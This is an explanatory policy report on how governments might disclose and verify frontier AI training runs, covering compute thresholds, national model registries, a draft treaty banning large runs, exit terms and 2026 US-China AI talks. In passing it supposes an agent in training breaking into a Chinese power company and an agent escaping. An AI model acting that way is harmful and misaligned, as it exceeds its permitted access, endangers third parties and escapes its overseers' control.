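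The two reports disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Scher and Thiergart include physical inspections as a form of verification, and these can begin at once, while Harack and colleagues assess whether governments could verify detailed rules without exposing their secrets. A government willing to admit foreign inspectors could therefore make a useful start on verification before the new equipment is ready.

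Both reports assume that a powerful state might try to cheat. The European Commission has an easier task when checking a company that wants to keep selling in Europe and could be fined 3% of its turnover. It can compare bills, schedules and internal messages without building a neutral data centre. The United States and China could not rely on such records from each other, because each would suspect the other government of helping to falsify them.

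### Does compute still pick out the right runs?

Accurate compute figures are useful only if compute identifies the runs that matter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute is the most suitable measure for choosing which models need closer attention. It tends to rise with capability and risk, companies can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it.

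Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected that such thresholds assume that new abilities come mainly from bigger pre-training runs. When he wrote in January 2025, companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pre-training runs and were turning to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He doubted that the EU's threshold would capture the gains from these models unless officials stretched the meaning of "cumulative" compute quite far.

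The Commission and the American states have since answered part of this objection by counting reinforcement learning towards their thresholds. Companies have also continued to build larger clusters. A rule that counts every stage of training can therefore still identify most of the biggest projects, even if pre-training makes up a smaller share of their training.

Counting compute across every training stage still understates changes that use little compute but are effective. In preference tuning, a developer trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for Tülu 405B, a model based on Llama 3.1, or roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. The model's average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that similar methods can greatly improve particular skills, including some that could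 matter for systemic risk.

Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a finished model performs when someone uses it. Suppose two companies each train a model with 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and declare that figure. One lets its model work on a hacking problem for a minute, and the other for a day. The second model may find a weakness that the first misses. Officials would learn more about this danger by testing a model with a generous time limit than by measuring its training compute more precisely.

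Better algorithms also make a fixed compute threshold less reliable. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a company could match the example model after three years with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold, though the new model would be just as capable of causing harm. A regulator concerned about a fixed level of danger would therefore want to lower the threshold over time.

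Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's training-compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and the AI Office could not examine hundreds of models thoroughly.

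The disagreement is about the purpose of the threshold. A high and rising threshold suits a regulator that wants early notice of new abilities, since these usually appear first in the largest runs. It is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, because smaller models can later acquire the same abilities. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But a developer below the threshold does not have to notify regulators about its compute, so officials would probably learn of such a model only when someone else warned them or the company released it.

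## What would a disclosure agreement written for training runs require?

An agreement on training runs would have to settle which facts governments exchange, how early they exchange them, who may read them, and what a government can do in response to what it learns. No such agreement exists, but researchers have published proposals that range from a national register of models to a full treaty. The most detailed draft aims to stop frontier training, so a declaration under it amounts to a request for permission. An earlier stage of the same plan, in which the United States and China would only tell each other about large runs in advance, is closer to a disclosure agreement.

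### A national register of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each government keep a confidential database of frontier models. Developers would report a model's size, the compute used at each stage of training, the amount, type and source of the data, the hardware in general terms, their security standards and their test results. They would confirm or update each entry twice a year. A developer that failed to register could be fined a percentage of its turnover, and companies would have to check that a frontier model was registered before using it.

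The register would hold most of the facts on Belfield's list, though not the dates of the run, the site or the plans for monitoring during training. Developers would have to register a model only before its public release, so the government would get these facts late. If the company in the example finished its 69-day run and then tested the model for two months, the government might first hear of the model around day 130. It might never hear of a model that the company kept for its own engineers.

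McKernon and colleagues deliberately keep registration modest. Developers would mostly submit information they already have, with no licence or compulsory safety standard attached. They also suggest that registers could help governments share information quickly after an extreme event. But each register would belong to one government, which would owe other governments nothing without a separate agreement.

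### From notice to approval

Belfield starts earlier, with a duty to tell the home government about a planned frontier run. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he expects this duty to grow as models become more capable. The company might next have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators already do for their work. The safety case would cover the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it, and outside assessors could criticise the case. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

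A safety case for the example run would be weakest at the start, when the company could only forecast the model's capabilities. It would be much stronger on day 69, before the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, because testers could by then examine the pre-trained model. If a rule required one safety case before pre-training and another before each later stage, the company could use new evidence as it became available.

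Belfield also proposes a way to look for unreported runs. An auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would grow out of cooperation between government AI safety institutes, and would later try out audits and inspections of data centres. To encourage countries to take part, a second agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. This threat would work best on countries that import their chips. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, and its effect on China would weaken as China's own chip industry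 grows.

Canada would know from certification that the United States had a working system for learning about training runs, but not that the example run was about to begin. Belfield's agency would need an additional rule to provide that notice, and he expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

### A treaty that would forbid the example run

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto over a technical body that ran the system day to day.

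The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires a declaration and approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. A further limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, meaning any training after the first stage. This limit is mainly meant for models that companies trained before the treaty.

Article IV, on training, works as follows:

1. Governments may not carry out runs above the limits or allow anyone in their jurisdiction to do so.
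2. Before a run above 10²² FLOP begins, the government gives the technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. The body's staff examine the material under supervision, with a log of who has seen what, and can ask for more documents. If they do not get enough access, the body can refuse the run.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. They may not take data or storage devices away.
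4. The technical body can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause.
5. The body shares information about declared runs with the United States and China.
6. A government that discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds must report it and halt it until the body approves.
7. The body can make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoes them.

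Runs below 10²² FLOP need no declaration. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach that threshold, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to cross it by accident.

The example run is 48 times the upper limit, so the treaty would forbid it. On the example cluster, a run would reach the declaration threshold after about 21 minutes and the upper limit after about 35 hours. The 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning would be 600 times the limit for post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more compute than the treaty would allow.

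The company could still do a training run a hundredth of the size. At 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the run would take its cluster about 17 hours. To get permission, the company would have to show its complete code and data to inspectors from two governments. The EU requires only a notice with a compute figure, even for a run a hundred times larger.

The treaty requires so much because better training methods would soon weaken a compute limit. If methods improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match the example model with 10²⁴ FLOP after about three and a half years. The treaty therefore also restricts research into such methods. Inspectors check the code for signs of forbidden research, and governments can interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and draw on whistleblowers and intelligence.

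It also includes a counting rule that would settle one possible dispute between inspectors and companies. Developers must count the operations in the format they used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a company that trained with 8-bit numbers could not halve its declared total by converting it to 16-bit operations.

Because a declaration can lead to a refusal, a company or government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have a strong reason not to declare it. The treaty therefore adds other checks. Governments must register every cluster larger than 16 H100s (the example cluster is about 1,250 times that size) within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A government that doubts another's compliance can demand an explanation, which is due within five days, half the time the Chemical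 Weapons Convention allows. An agreement that required only notice would also need some of these checks, but companies would have less to gain from lying because an honest notice could not stop their run.

### Who would read the declarations?

Under Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces and may not "filter or withhold" any of it, because each government is expected to trust only its own analysis. Other members get far less information. If a Canadian company wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would read its code, but Canada would have no general right to see an American company's declaration.

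The version of the training article on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, handles this differently. An international agency receives the declarations as a trusted intermediary, so that rival governments do not have to see each other's secrets. It shares nothing about the declarations unless it decides that a run breaks the treaty, in which case it must give every member enough information to judge for itself.

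The website version also has a different approval rule, under which a run may go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes, but governments can appeal against long delays. A 30-day wait would be tolerable for a run that a company had spent months planning, but long for one that takes 17 hours.

The intermediary protects companies much better, but China would have to take the agency's word that the American declarations were in order. It would have no file in which to find anything the agency missed. Sharing everything with both governments solves this problem but is worse for companies, since a foreign state could learn how they train their models.

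### Advance notice without a ban

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so they also describe how governments might build up to it in stages. They present these stages as one possible path, not a recommendation.

In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and releases above agreed thresholds. Once a year, they would exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems, including each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres. They would not exchange model weights or algorithms. Other countries could later disclose information voluntarily in the same format.

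If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the United States would have to tell China about the example run before it began. China could not veto the run or ask to see the code. The outline does not specify how many days' notice is required, whether the notice would include a compute figure, or whether a long reinforcement-learning stage would need a separate notice. Negotiators would have to settle these details, and the American government would need a way to find out about the run before it could notify China.

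| Proposal | What is in the disclosure | When | Who reads it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National register | Compute, data, model size, general hardware, security, test results | Before public release, with updates twice a year | Home government | Fine for failing to register |
| Notice leading to approval | Notice of the run; later, a safety case | Before the run | Home regulator, perhaps with outside assessors | At first nothing; later, possible refusal |
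| MIRI's second stage | Notice of large runs; yearly facts about capabilities, hardware and sites | Before the run and once a year | The other government | No stated consequence |
| MIRI's full treaty | All code and data, and estimated compute | Before any run above 10²² FLOP | Technical body, the United States and China | Approval, refusal or pause; ban above 10²⁴ |
| Website version of the treaty | All code and estimated compute, with supervised access to data | Before any run above 10²² FLOP | International agency; every member if it finds a violation | Approval, sometimes by silence; refusal or pause; ban above 10²⁴ |

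Only the second of the five stages would routinely give another government facts about a run while leaving the developer free to carry it out.

### What happens when a government leaves?

Recipients of disclosures keep the information after the agreement ends. Finke recommends that an agreement to cap training compute last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A government could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events occurred. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. Before leaving this treaty, a government would have to give up its large clusters and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

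Neither set of exit terms covers information that governments have already disclosed. The start date of a finished run is worthless to a rival and its total compute is worth little, but the location of a cluster stays useful for years. Training code is the most serious problem, because nobody can make an inspector forget a method that halves the cost of a run. A rival that learned the method could not lawfully use it on a large scale while the treaty lasted, but could do so once the treaty collapsed.

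The notice period is also a problem, because a government that has announced its departure remains a member until the period ends and would presumably keep receiving declarations. Four months is long enough to watch one 69-day run and most of another, and 12 months is long enough for five. The departing government could use that time to study its rivals while preparing its own run. Cutting off its access when it gave notice would prevent this, but it would then have little reason to keep reporting. The United States and Russia ended up in that position when they stopped exchanging data on their nuclear forces.

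An agreement could state that secrecy duties continue after a government leaves, and that it must return or destroy its files. Without such a clause, lawyers could argue about whether the secrecy duties continued, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it but keeps obligations that arose from carrying it out. Even with one, nobody could confirm that a foreign intelligence service had deleted its copies. Not handing over copies would be safer, which is a good reason for the rule that inspectors may not remove data, and for keeping code out of any agreement that requires only notice.

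### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 and 26 September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

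Before that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thought either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

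Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries the Chinese state news agency's more general account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

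None of these accounts mentions a duty to tell the other government about a training run. Exchanging testing practices would show China how American evaluators work, but not which model they are about to test.

The incident channel could be used to share facts about a run after something had gone wrong. Suppose that on day 40 of the example run's reinforcement learning, an agent broke into a Chinese power company. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A convincing message would probably have to identify the model responsible, explain that it was still in training, and state whether the company had stopped the run. The published terms would allow Washington to send this message but do not require it to, and they do not define "incident".

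A broader agreement looks unlikely for now. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Advance notice of large training runs would require much less of either government than a treaty, but neither has publicly proposed it.

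### The case against telling a rival

Companies would object first that disclosure helps their competitors. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and a rival that could read American training code might close much of that gap. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information. This is a strong objection to sharing code but a weak one to sharing a short notice. If China learned that an American company would start a run of between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in early March, it would know roughly when to expect a new model but not how to build one.

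A notice might also speed up the race, because a government that heard about a rival's unusually large run could respond by starting a bigger one. But governments also race when they know too little, as the United States did in the late 1950s when it greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Companies in that position may be more willing to slow down if they can see what their rivals are doing.

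Requiring notice when the company commits its chips, about two weeks before training, could reduce the danger of a rival racing to match the run, because a rival that had not already reserved a cluster would need months to prepare. It could still plan a larger run for later. Notice would calm a government that had imagined something worse, but it could alarm one that had believed it was ahead.

Intelligence agencies could use the disclosures to choose targets. This risk is especially serious under Scher and colleagues' treaty, which requires governments to register the location of their clusters and also lets members sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a cluster being used to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that secrecy about location is already mostly lost. They think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, half the size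 of the example cluster. That is a fair answer about location, but it does not address what foreign inspectors would learn inside the building, such as its layout and security routines. A notice that named only a region would avoid the problem but would be harder to check.

The burdens would also be unequal. The United States would send most of the notices because its companies carry out most of the largest runs. It would receive fewer from China, but these would cover runs that are harder to observe from outside than American ones, since American companies tend to announce their plans and American journalists report on them. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, smaller countries would submit to American and Chinese inspectors without gaining an equal right to information. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the two countries lead the field and that a small council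 can act quickly, but other governments might reasonably see it as two rivals supervising everyone else.

Governments could address several of these objections by combining a trusted intermediary with minimal notices. For the example run, the American government would send an international agency the compute estimate of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of chips, the dates and the site. The agency would check that the figures were consistent and tell every member only that a run in a certain compute range would start in a certain week. It would release more details if the company missed an agreed safety test or an agent escaped. Canada and China would receive the same notice, and neither would learn the exact site.

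The arrangement would depend on an agency that both Washington and Beijing trusted to keep secrets and to disclose information when it should. Hackers would target its files, so the agency would be wise not to collect training code. Governments would also have to agree in advance on which events would allow it to release details, because a government embarrassed by an accident would have a strong incentive to argue that the accident did not qualify.
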